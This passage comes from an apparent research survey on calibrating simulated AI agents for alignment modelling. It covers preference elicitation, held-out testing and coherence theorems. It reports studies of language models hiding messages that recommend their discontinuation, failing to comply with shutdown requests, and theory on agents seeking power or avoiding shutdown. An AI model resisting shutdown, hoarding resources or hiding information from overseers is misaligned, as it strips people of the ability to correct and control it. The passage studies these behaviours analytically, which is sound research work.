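Researchers collecting such data should keep the task the same and vary only the outcome. Ackerman points out that a model that says it likes a task may be predicting that it will do the task well. If so, a link between liking and performance would not show that liking made the model try harder. Task choice needs its own weight, and the evidence here is more direct because the models in the study by Wang and colleagues had to carry out the task they chose. Among other things, these models avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome, a preference that a helpful and honest assistant should not have.

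The weight also affects how often an agent hands back control. In the three-option example, gathering resources (R), finishing the task (F) and H have utilities of 2, 1 and 0. Suppose the user has asked the agent to finish the task, which adds s = 2 to F, and λ is 1.

| w | R | F | H | At least one H in ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 71% | 4% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 17% | 77% | 6% | 48% |
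| 0.1 | 12% | 79% | 10% | 64% |
| 0 | 11% | 79% | 11% | 68% |

With w = 0, the agent still gathers resources in 11% of rounds, only because its choices are noisy. The modeller should report this run with the others, since only the increase above 11% comes from the elicited preferences.

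## Building a calibrated simulation and testing it on held-out behaviour

A simulated agent with separate weights for recommending, refusing and working also needs utilities, a choice sensitivity, context shifts and a discount rate. The modeller will know few of these precisely, and a simulation can produce a precise-looking result even if several of them are wrong. The following procedure keeps the uncertainty visible and holds out some real behaviour for testing.

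1. Choose the real agent and the setting. This means one version of one language model, with its instructions, tools, temperature and reasoning setting, and a written description of each option. Set the test cases aside now, and write down how close a prediction must come to count as a success.
2. Measure the model's choices among the simulation's own options, in both orders and several wordings, with repeats. Record every answer.
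3. Fit the utilities, λ and the context shifts to the individual answers.
4. Carry the uncertainty into the simulation. Draw a complete set of parameters from those compatible with the data, run the simulation, and repeat with new draws.
5. Vary each parameter in turn, including those that nobody has measured, and report the value at which the conclusion changes.
6. Predict the behaviour that was set aside, and compare the predictions with those of simple baselines.

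Before step 4, it is worth checking that the simulated world works. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) does this before testing any behaviour rule. In its version of Schelling's household model, some households must be willing and able to move, and the outcome must have room to rise or fall. Similarly, if a simulated overseer never accepts control when an agent offers it, the agent's λ can't affect the result.

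### One hundred rounds of the three-option example

For the softmax agent with a cycle rate of 1% (λd = 2.57), gathering resources (R) is worth 2, finishing the task (F) is worth 1 and handing back control (H) is worth 0. The agent picks R in 92.4% of rounds, F in 7.1% and H in 0.5%, which gives the 42% chance mentioned earlier of picking H at least once in 100 rounds. A fixed-objective agent with the same ranking never picks H.

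Reversing the utilities gives a well-meaning agent that hands back control in 92.4% of rounds and gathers resources in 0.5%. It therefore has the same 42% chance of gathering resources at least once in 100 rounds, while its fixed-objective version never would. So adding noise makes a badly aimed agent look safer and a well-meaning one look more dangerous. The two kinds of slip may not matter equally, because handing back control once could let a person switch the agent off for good, whereas a person might be able to undo a single purchase of computing power.

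These figures assume that the agent draws new noise in every round. The table shows what happens if each choice lasts longer or if λd is slightly different. The values 2.07 and 3.07 are the ends of the 95% interval that a modeller would get from 100 answers on each of the three pairs.

| λd | How long each choice lasts | At least one H in 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 2.57 | One round | 42% |
| 2.07 | One round | 75% |
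| 3.07 | One round | 19% |
| 2.57 | Ten rounds | 5% |
| 2.57 | The whole run | 0.5% |

Even with 300 answers, the result could be from 19% to 75%. With 3,000 answers the range would narrow to 33% to 52%, but only if the noise is independent. More answers to isolated questions would not help with the last two rows, because for those the modeller has to observe the model over many rounds of the same task.

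### Separate measurements and tuning

In many fields, calibration means adjusting parameters until the simulation's output matches reality. Evans, Ganesh and colleagues (2025), in *ADAGE*, a general framework for simulations with adaptive agents, describe this as an outer program that tunes hidden parameters to maximize

−|m − φ|

where m is some result of the simulation, such as a market price, and φ is its real value.

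Suppose a real agent hands back control in 42% of its 100-round runs. A modeller could match this figure with the softmax agent above, or equally well with an agent that hands back control immediately in 42% of contexts and never in the rest. The match is no evidence for either agent, because the modeller fitted each one to produce it. In ten-round runs, the softmax agent would hand back control at least once in 5% of runs, and the other agent in 42%. If the modeller had instead estimated λ from separate pairwise questions, the 42% figure would have tested the simulation, because the simulation could have failed to match it.

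Tuning also requires a real outcome to match. Modellers have no record of AI takeovers, so for the disasters that many alignment simulations are about, they can only measure the parameters separately. For ordinary behaviour, they can reasonably combine the two methods. They might measure utilities and λ with questions, tune the duration of the noise on one set of agent runs, and test the simulation on another.

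Neither method guarantees that the parameters will stay the same when the environment changes. Economists call this problem the Lucas critique. People adapt to a new policy, so a model with fixed behaviour rules can mispredict the policy's effects. A simulation that compares two kinds of oversight has the same weakness. The modeller can check for it by measuring the language model's choices under each kind.

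Work on financial markets gives an example of separate measurement. In *Calibrating Behavioral Parameters with Large Language Models*, Yee and Sharma (2026) tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Pro for eight biases that economists have found in human investors. On most measures the models were less biased than people. For example, people weigh a loss about 2.25 times as heavily as an equal gain, while the models weighed it between 1.12 and 1.90 times as heavily. Telling a model to act as a loss-averse investor raised this ratio to 3.0.

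*Large Language Models as Calibrated Measurement Instruments for Behavioral Parameters* (Yee and Koh, 2026), a later version of this work, uses one of the measured parameters in a simulated market. This parameter, θ, is the fraction of an asset's latest change in value that a trader expects to see again. GPT-4o mini, told to believe that trends persist, had a θ of 0.88 in a forecasting task. Yee and Koh gave this value to half of the traders without adjusting it to fit market data. They report that simulated returns one to six months apart had an average correlation of 0.18, compared with 0.14 in historical US share prices. With the human value of θ, 0.60, the correlation was 0.12.

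Keeping the measurement separate from the target is good practice, but the result itself is doubtful. In the published equations, the price is proportional to

v(t) + (θ/2)(v(t) − v(t−1))

where v is the asset's underlying value. A rise in v pushes the price too high at once, and the excess disappears in the next period. Successive price changes should therefore have a correlation of about −0.28 when θ is 0.88, and changes further apart should have none. Perhaps the program used different equations from the paper. The value of 0.88 also describes how GPT-4o mini follows an instruction to extrapolate. Told to be rational, the models still had a θ of 0.44, but the rational traders in the simulated market have a θ of zero.

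### Has anyone calibrated an alignment simulation?

No published simulation of alignment failure appears to have taken its agents' parameters from measurements of a language model. In a more typical approach, Saklakov assumes values for the reward, the cost of takeover and the discount factor, and also assumes that every takeover attempt succeeds. Calibrating such a model would require measuring how often real agents succeed as well as what they prefer.

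The closest work comes from the UK AI Security Institute. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, placed 23 language models in 11 scenarios where they could do something that people would disapprove of, such as hiding a message that recommended discontinuing the AI. The researchers independently varied 12 features of each scenario, including whether the AI's goals conflicted with people's, whether anyone would review its actions, and the date. From more than 600,000 samples they fitted

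log-odds of the action = b + c₁(F₁) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂)

where b is the baseline for one model in one scenario and each c is the effect of a feature F. The fit is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for every effect, which a modeller could use directly in step 4.

Features relevant to a strategic agent, such as a conflict of goals, explained about as much of the behaviour as other features did. Surprisingly, whether the action would achieve its purpose made little difference, although it should matter a great deal to an agent with a fixed objective. Järviniemi and colleagues caution that their cues about whether the action would work were subtle and that the models may have missed them.

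The study's effects are more reusable than its baselines, because the researchers had to redesign their scenarios until some misbehaviour appeared. A modeller could take an effect from the study and measure the baseline in the simulation itself. How much an effect changes behaviour over many rounds depends heavily on that baseline. If a conflict of goals doubles the odds of an action, a rate of 1% per round becomes about 2%, and the chance of at least one such action in 100 rounds rises from 63% to 86%. With a baseline of 10% per round, the same doubling would hardly change the chance over 100 rounds, which is already close to 100%.

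Redesigning scenarios can also bias a test. Suppose a scenario that threatens the AI with replacement produces no misbehaviour, and researchers rewrite it until it does. The final version's misbehaviour rate will be unusually high partly by luck, so if they then remove the threat, the rate will probably fall even if the threat had no effect. To limit this bias, Järviniemi and colleagues tried out their changes on random combinations of features and randomly chosen models. A modeller who edits test scenarios should do the same.

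The study does not provide a simulated agent. Its regression does not explicitly represent the model's beliefs, goals, or expectations about the results of its actions, so it cannot predict how the model would respond to a feature outside the list of 12.

### Harder and harder held-out tests

Researchers who simulate people often depend on old experiments for comparison, and new ones are slow and expensive. Here the target is a language model, so the modeller can generate new test data whenever they are needed. If a simulation fails a test and the modeller changes it in response, those test data become fitting data, but testing the revised simulation on new data requires only more queries.

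The easiest test holds out some pairs of options. When Mazeika and colleagues did this, GPT-4o's fitted utilities predicted 92% of the held-out choices. But the fit had already used each option in those pairs in other questions with the same wording. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar distinction in work on human behaviour, between predicting how new participants will respond in a familiar experiment and predicting the results of an entirely new one.

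A harder test holds out whole wordings, so that no wording appears in both the fitting data and the test. The way a choice is presented can greatly change an agent's behaviour. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) put twelve open-weight models through five classic social experiments, in 9,115 runs. Listing the two actions in the opposite order lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma by 58 percentage points. In the three experiments with enough runs for significance tests, presenting the same information in another form made a significant difference in 8 of 71 comparisons, while changing the content, such as by giving the agents a self-interested persona, did so in 56 of 111.

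Bin Tareaf graded each finding as exploratory, robust or transferable. None was transferable, and the only robust one was that groups of agents settle on a shared name for something. These grades matter less here because a transferable finding has to match human results, which is irrelevant when the simulation represents language models, and because the models tested were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. But the sensitivity to order and persona would be a problem for any simulation of these models.

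New tasks are harder still. Mooney, Woldense and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?*, had nine small open models play invented Americans, who rated topics such as taxes or Coca-Cola versus Pepsi and then discussed them in pairs. Another model scored how much each pair agreed, from 1 to 5. In the model the researchers examined most closely, average agreement fell from 3.76 for pairs with identical ratings to 1.90 for pairs with opposite ratings. However, pairs scored 4.8 when both agents strongly liked a topic and only 2.6 when both strongly disliked it. A simulation based on the gap between ratings would predict the overall trend but miss this difference. Some tasks may show no effect of preferences at all, as with the essays and reports that Zhou and Ackerman collected.

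It also helps to include tasks in which a familiar answer is wrong. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Both normally get nothing after a rejection, but Bin Tareaf changed the rules so that the responder received 40 points for rejecting. Of the twelve models, only the one trained to reason rejected offers below 40 and accepted the rest. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, even one of 10 points. A simulated agent fitted to the ordinary game could look well calibrated and still fail here, because it would respond to payoffs that the real model ignores.

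*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tests how a model responds to a shutdown request inserted into a recording of a multi-step agent run. The recording can come from a different model, so almost any log can supply new tests. The study gave seven models the same six requests at ten points in each recording, for a total of 63,000 tests. The recordings covered bug fixes from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2, and real developers' sessions. The table shows how often four of the models failed to comply.

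| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2 | Developers' sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

A modeller who calibrated a simulated Qwen on the bug fixes would have predicted about 27 failures in the 3,000 Terminal-Bench tests, but there were about 350. Failure rates also depended on when the request came. Qwen's rate on Terminal-Bench fell from 21.6% for requests near the start of the recordings to 2.9% for those near the end, while DeepSeek's rate on SWE-bench rose from 1.6% to 6.1%. A simulated agent with a constant chance of failure per step would reproduce neither change.

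Wording mattered even within one kind of task. In the developers' sessions, Qwen failed to comply with 18.2% of plain requests to stop, three times its average failure rate in those sessions. These tests can help set how a simulated agent responds when someone asks it to stop, but they don't show how often it would hand back control unasked, which is what H means in the three-option example.

The hardest test uses a new version of the language model. Yee and Koh found correlations above 0.85 between the parameters of GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but these would be just as high if every parameter had doubled. A more informative test would predict the new version's choices with the old parameters, then refit the simulation and predict other choices. If the simulation succeeds only after refitting, its structure may be sound and its old parameters out of date. If it fails both times, refitting the parameters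 will not be enough.

### Scores and baselines

Accuracy is a poor score for these tests. Suppose the real agent behaves exactly like the softmax agent with λd = 2.57, and we use four simple models to predict its choices. The table gives each model's accuracy when we take its most probable option as its prediction, and its log loss. Log loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the option the agent chose, so lower is better.

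| Predictor | Accuracy | Log loss | Predicted chance of at least one H in 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 33% | 1.10 | Almost 100% |
| Fixed-objective agent | 92% | Infinite | 0% |
| Fixed-objective agent that picks at random in 11% of rounds | 92% | 0.32 | 98% |
| Softmax agent with the correct λ | 92% | 0.29 | 42% |

The last three models are equally accurate, yet their predictions for 100 rounds range from 0% to 98%. Log loss distinguishes them, although the gap between 0.32 and 0.29 looks small. The modeller should therefore also score the quantity the simulation is about, here how many runs contain an H.

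A fixed-objective agent is a useful baseline because it shows whether the extra parameters improve anything. Frequency matching is an equally important baseline. It predicts that each option will be as common as it was in the fitting data, and it does as well as the correct softmax agent unless the setting changes. If new instructions raise the utility of H from 0 to 1, the softmax agent predicts that H will rise from 0.5% to 6.6% of choices, while frequency matching still predicts 0.5%. A simulation that can't beat frequency matching after such a change has learned nothing useful about the agent's preferences. This could happen, since a fixed bluffing rate beat the game-theoretic model for all five models that Pechon-Elkins and Chun tested.

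Frequency matching needs a small correction for events that did not occur in the fitting data. Grok never failed to stop on SWE-bench, so plain frequency matching would give zero probability to the dozen or so failures on Terminal-Bench. Adding a fraction of an event to each count before computing the rates avoids this. Even if an agent never picks H in 300 independent rounds, its true rate could be as high as 1%, and at that rate it would hand back control at least once in 63% of 100-round runs.

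How often the real model agrees with itself is a natural standard for judging a simulation's predictions of individual choices. Hullman and colleagues cite a study in which simulated people reproduced participants' survey answers 85% as accurately as the participants themselves did two weeks later. Two runs of the softmax agent above make the same choice in 86% of rounds. A simulated copy that draws its own noise should therefore agree with the real agent about 86% of the time, and it would not be defective for falling short of 100%.

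The modeller also has to set the passing mark in advance and keep to it. Bin Tareaf did this when comparing simulations with people. For example, first-round contributions to a common fund passed only if the whole 90% interval for the difference was within ten percentage points of zero. With 200 real runs, of which 42% contained an H, the interval would extend about six points either way, so a simulation could pass only if its prediction was within about four points of the observed figure. Yee and Koh's results show why the mark should be strict. They define strong validation as a value within 20% of the human one, but the highest values for the four biases they rate as strong are 29% to 56% above the human values.

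### Right totals from the wrong individuals

A simulation can predict a total correctly even when its agents don't behave like the real ones. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, June 2026) compared nine open-weight models with more than 1,200 people who had played a repeated prisoner's dilemma on a network. In each round, players saw what their neighbours had done and decided whether to cooperate. The researchers focused on a version of Llama 4 because its average cooperation was closest to the human figure. Cooperation among its copies fell at first and then levelled off, as it had among the people.

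The individual agents were much less realistic. On a grid network, cooperation rates had a standard deviation of 17 percentage points among people and 7 among agents. After defecting, the agents also responded to cooperative neighbours in the opposite way to people. Making a fifth of the agents choose at random improved the match in some respects but did not correct how the others responded to their neighbours.

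Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues also used a version of frequency matching, in which every player cooperates at random at the average human rate. On a network where some players had many more neighbours than others, these random players came closer to the spread of human cooperation rates than Llama 4 did. The comparison was slightly unfair because the random players started with the correct average. Even so, a language model that reproduces the spread less well than random players can't represent individual differences well.

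Such differences can decide the outcome of an alignment simulation. Suppose 1,000 agents grab resources in 1% of rounds on average, and a monitor permanently removes any agent that does so. If every agent has the same 1% chance per round, the monitor will have removed about 630 of them after 100 rounds. If ten agents always grab resources and the rest never do, it removes those ten in the first round and no agent grabs resources after that. Both populations start with the same average, so a test of the average can't distinguish them. The modeller also has to compare the spread across copies and contexts, and how each agent responds to the previous round.

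Early agreement can be misleading too. In Bin Tareaf's common-fund game, eight of eleven models matched people's contributions in the first round, but none did in the tenth. People contribute less as the game goes on, but only one model did the same. A much simpler program that contributes more when others do reproduced this decline, with its contributions falling from 48% of its money to 7%. Tests of a calibrated simulation should therefore cover the last rounds of a run and include a simple rule like this one as a baseline.

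### Correcting a simulation with real runs

A simulation that fails narrowly may still be useful. Hullman and colleagues contrast two ways of using imperfect simulated data. Some researchers show that a simulation matches reality in one setting and then trust it in related ones, which gives no guarantee against systematic error. Others use statistical calibration, which combines many simulated results with a smaller number of real ones and adjusts for the difference between them.

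Suppose the simulated agent hands back control at least once in 42% of 10,000 runs across varied settings. The modeller then runs the real language model in 200 of these settings, chosen at random. The real model hands back control in 30% of these runs, compared with 40% for the simulated agent in the same settings. The simulation therefore overestimates the rate by about ten points, so the corrected estimate is 32%.

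The correction helps only if the simulation predicts which settings are more likely to lead to an H. If the simulated and real outcomes were unrelated across settings, the corrected estimate would have a standard error of about 4.8 points. Counting the 200 real runs alone would give 3.2 points, so the modeller would do better to ignore the simulation. The correction also applies only to the model and the range of settings that the real runs cover. A future model has no real runs to correct with, so the modeller has to rely on how well earlier calibrations predicted new versions.

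## When a fixed objective is a justified assumption

With no real runs of future systems to correct against, many modellers simply give the simulated agent a fixed objective. One way to defend this is to argue from measured coherence to an objective, in four steps:

| Claim | Kind of step |
|---|---|
| The model's choices are coherent | Empirical |
| So a utility function represents them | A theorem |
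| So the model has that function as its objective | Neither, because it depends on what having an objective means |
| So the model will pursue that objective in new settings | Empirical |

### From choices to a utility function

The best-known theorem of this kind comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. In the version given in *Math for AI safety* (2026), an agent whose preferences satisfy four axioms (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence) behaves as if it maximizes expected utility. The "as if" is needed because the theorem concerns the pattern of the preferences, not the process that produces them.

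The theorem also covers preferences among all possible gambles, whereas researchers only have a finite list of choices. Andrews therefore recommends theorems for finite data, such as Afriat's theorem about purchases. A 2015 theorem by Echenique and Saito covers finite data on choices under uncertainty. Suppose an agent divides a budget between tickets that pay $1 if it rains and tickets that pay $1 if it stays dry. It buys more rain tickets even though they cost twice as much. If each extra dollar is worth no more to the agent than the last, it must consider rain at least twice as likely as dry weather. If it then buys more dry tickets when the prices are equal, it must consider dry weather at least as likely as rain. No set of probabilities and utilities can explain both purchases. Echenique and Saito proved that such a set exists if and only if the data contain no contradiction of this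 kind, including contradictions that involve longer chains of purchases.

A common objection is that it is too easy to find a utility function that fits an agent's choices. For any finite set of consistent choices, a modeller can rank the options to match the choices and number them in that order. Even inconsistent choices fit a utility function if the modeller describes the outcomes in enough detail. Suppose that over five rounds an agent gathers resources, finishes its task, gathers resources again, hands back control, and gathers resources again. A function that assigns 1 to this exact sequence and 0 to every other fits the agent's behaviour perfectly but doesn't help predict the sixth round. AI Impacts gives the example of a creature that just twitches, which also maximizes some utility function.

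*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarizes AI researcher Rohin Shah's argument that maximizing a utility function does not make a system goal-directed, because any behaviour maximizes some utility function but not all behaviour is goal-directed. The comment accepts the argument as sound but contends that it overlooks a connection between coherence and goals.

Predicting new choices answers the objection well, because a function invented to fit old choices would not predict new ones. GPT-4o's fitted utilities predicted 92% of held-out pairs. Even with only 100 independent pairs, that result would be about 10¹⁸ times as likely under a single ranking with an 8% error rate as under coin tossing.

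However, held-out pairs cannot distinguish between two objectives that predict the same choices. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys and came to value the keys themselves. When there were plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. As long as keys are scarce, an agent that wants keys and an agent that wants open chests behave in much the same way, so more tests with scarce keys would not tell them apart. A modeller has to test the real system in situations where the candidate objectives lead to different choices.

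### From a utility function to an objective

Philosophers disagree about what it takes to have a goal. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, consider two requirements: internal representations and dispositions to act. Researchers can read utilities from a model's activations, which is relevant to the first requirement. The evidence on the second is mixed, since a model's preferences predict its advice much better than they predict the quality of its work.

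Interpretationists such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, by contrast, hold that a system has beliefs and desires if its behaviour makes sense as rational in light of them (*AI Wellbeing*, 2025). On this view, the right pattern of behaviour is enough, without any further hidden fact about the system. But the pattern has to cover how the system would act in general, and answers to forced choices are a small part of that.

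*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on AI scheming, objects to attributing goals to models because a prompt can make the same model play many characters. Andrews advises researchers to keep the role fixed within each set of consistency tests, since it is unclear whether answers given in different roles should agree. A model could therefore pass every test in every role and still have a different objective in each.

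A modeller who only wants predictions can leave the philosophical question open. The simulated agent just has to choose as the real system would in the simulated settings, so behaviour in new settings is the most important evidence. *Math for AI safety* describes a theory that could predict an agent's effective utility function from its training as an important future advance. Until someone develops one, modellers have to rely on tests.

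### Does avoiding losses require a utility function?

Nobody can test future systems, so some researchers try to infer how coherent these systems will be from how competent they will be. They argue that an agent that does not maximize expected utility will sometimes follow a dominated strategy, which leaves it worse off by its own standards than another available strategy would. The researchers conclude that highly capable agents will maximize expected utility, because such agents will avoid dominated strategies.

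The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that no theorem supports the first premise. The results that people cite, often called "coherence theorems", establish other things:

| Result | What it establishes | Why it is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem | Preferences that satisfy the four axioms have an expected utility representation | It does not mention losses |
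| Savage's theorem | A similar result that also derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences | It does not mention losses |
| Dutch book theorem | A bookmaker can guarantee a profit if and only if the agent's probabilities are inconsistent | It constrains beliefs, not preferences |
| Complete class theorem | An undominated strategy maximizes expected utility for some set of probabilities | It assumes complete and transitive preferences |

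Money-pump arguments concern losses, but they rest on assumptions about how agents choose, which Thornley disputes in the case of completeness. Suppose an agent cannot rank handing back control (H) against either finishing its task (F) or a slightly worse version of F (F−). A trader offers H in exchange for F, and then F− in exchange for H. If the agent tosses a coin at each offer, it has a one in four chance of ending up with F− when it could have kept F.

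But the agent's preferences do not force it to accept both trades. It can follow the rule of never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up F, it refuses F−, which it did not prefer to H anyway. This agent avoids the loss but has no utility function. If we treated the missing rankings as ties, H would have to equal both F and F−, although F is better than F−. Gustafsson's money-pump arguments for the other three axioms assume completeness, so they do not apply to this agent.

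The debate has practical stakes because Thornley has proposed using missing rankings to build agents that do not resist shutdown.

John Wentworth and David Lorell reply in *Why Not Subagents?* that such agents miss out on gains even if nobody can exploit them. In their example, John and David share a pizza and change the topping only if both agree. They value the toppings as follows:

| Topping | John | David |
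|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can get stuck with mushroom although both prefer pepperoni. Suppose that half the time they have mushroom and can swap it for anchovy, and half the time they have anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni. With the vetoes, John's average score is 1.5 and David's is 2. If both give up their vetoes, they get anchovy as often as before and pepperoni instead of mushroom, which raises both averages by 0.5. If one kind of offer is more common, they can keep the amount of anchovy the same by accepting that offer only some of the time. Their joint choices then follow a single ranking, so Wentworth and Lorell conclude that agents with incomplete preferences have a reason to complete them.

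Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge several weaknesses in their argument, which they do not present as a rigorous proof. John and David ignore the future when they trade but consider it when they make their agreement. The argument also assumes that the two expect the same offers.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* disputes their conclusion. It proposes a rule similar to Thornley's, under which an agent compares whole plans and never switches to one that is worse than a plan it could have chosen earlier. It proves that an agent following this rule and reasoning backwards from the end of a decision problem avoids dominated plans, even under uncertainty. It also addresses the worry that such an agent would gradually come to act as if its preferences were complete. For example, if a mule that cannot compare hay with water walks towards the hay, an observer can predict where it will end up, but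 the mule has not acquired a preference for hay.

Both sides assume agents that can plan or commit themselves in advance, and neither shows what preferences training will produce. Developers might also find it easier to build equally capable agents with complete preferences, and agents with incomplete preferences could then be rare unless someone designs them deliberately. Avoiding losses is therefore a reason to include a maximizer among the scenarios for future systems, but not to leave out the others.

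A forced choice produces an answer even when the model has no ranking between the options, but a modeller can test for a missing ranking between F and H by adding a small bonus to F. Suppose the model chooses F over H half the time, and F with the bonus over plain F 90% of the time. Softmax with fixed utilities then predicts that the model will also choose F with the bonus over H 90% of the time. If it still does so only about half the time, that would suggest a missing ranking, though unusually noisy judgements of H could have the same effect.

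### Five models of the same agent

A modeller who rejects a permanent objective still has to decide what replaces it. The table compares five possibilities, including the fixed-objective agent itself.

| Agent model | Measurement that would support it | Measurement that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed utility | The same option wins in every repeat, wording, role and task | The choice changes when the outcomes do not |
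| Fixed utility plus noise | One set of utilities predicts the choice shares for new pairs, and errors are independent | Majority choices form a cycle, or errors persist within a context |
| Utility drawn at the start of each episode | Choices agree within an episode but differ between episodes with the same prompt | Choices agree no more within an episode than between episodes |
| Utility that depends on context | A given wording or role shifts choices in the same direction every time | Choice shares stay the same across wordings and roles |
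| Goal taken from the instruction | Choices reverse when the instruction reverses the goal | The model keeps pursuing its usual goal despite the new instruction |

The tests of wording and option order are evidence against a permanent utility function in most of the models studied. Adding noise to such a function gives a useful approximation for many forced choices, but does not explain the majority cycles that Chawla and colleagues found.

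Drawing a utility function for each episode can also simulate missing rankings. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* uses a theorem by Richard Bradley that represents an agent with incomplete preferences by a set of pairs, each containing a probability function and a utility function. The agent prefers one option to another only if that option is better under every pair. A simulation could draw one pair for each episode, so that the agent is consistent within an episode but different episodes settle the missing rankings differently. But like the mixture of rankings, this does not fit a model that answers a fixed prompt with a single token.

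The instruction may matter most for agents that carry out tasks. Tarsney describes a typical design in which a user states an objective in ordinary language, a language model makes a plan, and the surrounding software carries it out. *AI Wellbeing* cites a 2023 study by Park and colleagues in which one agent's initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agents in that study also considered their goals when deciding whether to pay attention to something new.

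Such an agent may still have other concerns. Thorstad told GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. GPT-4o refused, giving the prevention of suffering as its reason. This was one hypothetical question, and an agent with tools might act differently, but the answer does not fit an agent whose only objective is the assigned one. A simulation could combine the assigned goal with default preferences and test how strongly each affects the agent's actions.

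A single experiment could distinguish between the five models. The researcher has the system choose between F and H twice and checks whether the choices agree. In the next table, the fixed-objective agent always chooses F, and the other agents choose it 80% of the time overall. The agent in the last row does so because 80% of users ask for F.

| Agent model | Same episode | New episode, same prompt | New wording, same goal | Instruction with the opposite goal |
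|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed utility | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fixed utility plus noise | 68% | 68% | 68% | 68% |
| Utility drawn for each episode | 100% | 68% | 68% | 68% |
| Utility that depends on context | 100% | 100% | 68% | 68% |
| Goal taken from the instruction | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The 68% is the chance that two independent choices agree (0.8² + 0.2²). The context-dependent agent has no other noise in this example and treats a new instruction like any other new wording. A real system would probably show a mixture of these patterns.

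A fixed objective can be a reasonable assumption within one run even if the system has no permanent objective. If the real system's choices almost always agree with each other within an episode, the modeller can draw an objective at the start of each run and keep it until the end. The modeller then needs measurements of how often each objective occurs, and some test episodes should be as long as the simulated ones.

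### Maximizers as "what if" models

Modellers can also defend an uncalibrated maximizer if they use it to work out what follows when a system has a certain goal, and make no claim about current models. They can then find a flaw in a proposed safeguard before anyone builds a system that could exploit it.

Some conclusions do not even require assuming a particular goal. Tarsney models an agent's situation as a tree of choices and chance events, and measures power by the range of probabilities over final outcomes that the agent can bring about. The agent maximizes expected utility, but its utility function is chosen at random. No outcome is more likely than another to have high utility, no utility function is ruled out in advance, and the agent almost certainly cares about some outcomes more than others.

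Suppose gathering resources lets an agent choose any of three final outcomes, while continuing with its task allows only two of them. Each outcome is equally likely to be its favourite. In a third of cases the favourite is the extra outcome, so the agent gathers resources. In the rest it has no preference between the two paths and picks one at random. Overall, it gathers resources two-thirds of the time. This illustrates Tarsney's result that a random agent is more likely than not to choose a path that offers every option another path does, plus others.

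The result is fragile, because half of that two-thirds comes from indifferent agents choosing at random. If gathering resources carries even a tiny penalty, those agents will decline, and at most a third of agents will still gather them.

Tarsney has a stronger result for resources that help with any goal. Suppose the resources raise an agent's chance of bringing about whichever of three outcomes it wants from 60% to 90%, with the remaining probability split evenly between the other two. Almost every possible agent then wants the resources and would accept at least a small loss to get them. Tarsney argues that survival often has similar value, since a surviving agent can usually still choose to do nothing, which is the only option left to a destroyed one.

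But many real choices involve trade-offs, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can settle all of them without information about the agent's goals. Suppose there are ten outcomes. One path lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The other lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 25%, leaving the other nine equally likely. The table gives the best expected utility on each path for two kinds of agent.

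| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Raise one outcome to 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Values nine outcomes at 1 and one at 0 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Values one outcome at 1 and nine at 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

Agents choose the first path if they are easy to please and the second if they are hard to please. The theory is more useful for predicting how agents behave when they could gain almost complete control, because nearly any expected utility maximizer would find such control attractive unless gaining it meant giving up a lot or the alternative was already very good. Tarsney adds that the theory may provide little insight into agents in a world with many competing powers.

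Thorstad explains why these results are not a forecast of catastrophe. Power can help with many goals without agents pursuing it, and agents can pursue it without going so far as to permanently disempower humanity. For example, money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank to get it, because other people's welfare and the law matter to Thorstad too.

Thorstad also questions arguments that count how many possible goals favour an action, such as a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. Under that theorem, most ways of reassigning an agent's values among outcomes favour keeping options open, which usually means avoiding shutdown. But an agent acts on the values it has, and training may make some values far more likely than others. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and does not consider this preference a matter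 of luck just because someone could swap the two values on paper.

The count of outcomes can also depend on how designers set up the options. Suppose shutdown leads to one outcome, staying on leads to nine others, and each of the ten is equally likely to be the agent's favourite. The agent then avoids shutdown 90% of the time. If designers replace the shutdown state with 91 harmless states, such as different ways of counting sheep, the agent stays on only 9% of the time. Thorstad uses a similar example, called "Dreamland", to pose a dilemma. Either agents would really enter Dreamland, in which case the danger is easy to remove, or they would recognize it as equivalent to shutdown, in which case counting outcomes was already a poor guide to their behaviour.

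Thorstad's objections leave Tarsney's conditional results intact. Tarsney does not claim that real AI systems have random goals, and notes that calculating probabilities would require assumptions about how goals are distributed. Even then, the results would apply only to expected utility maximizers.

### When the "what if" defence fails
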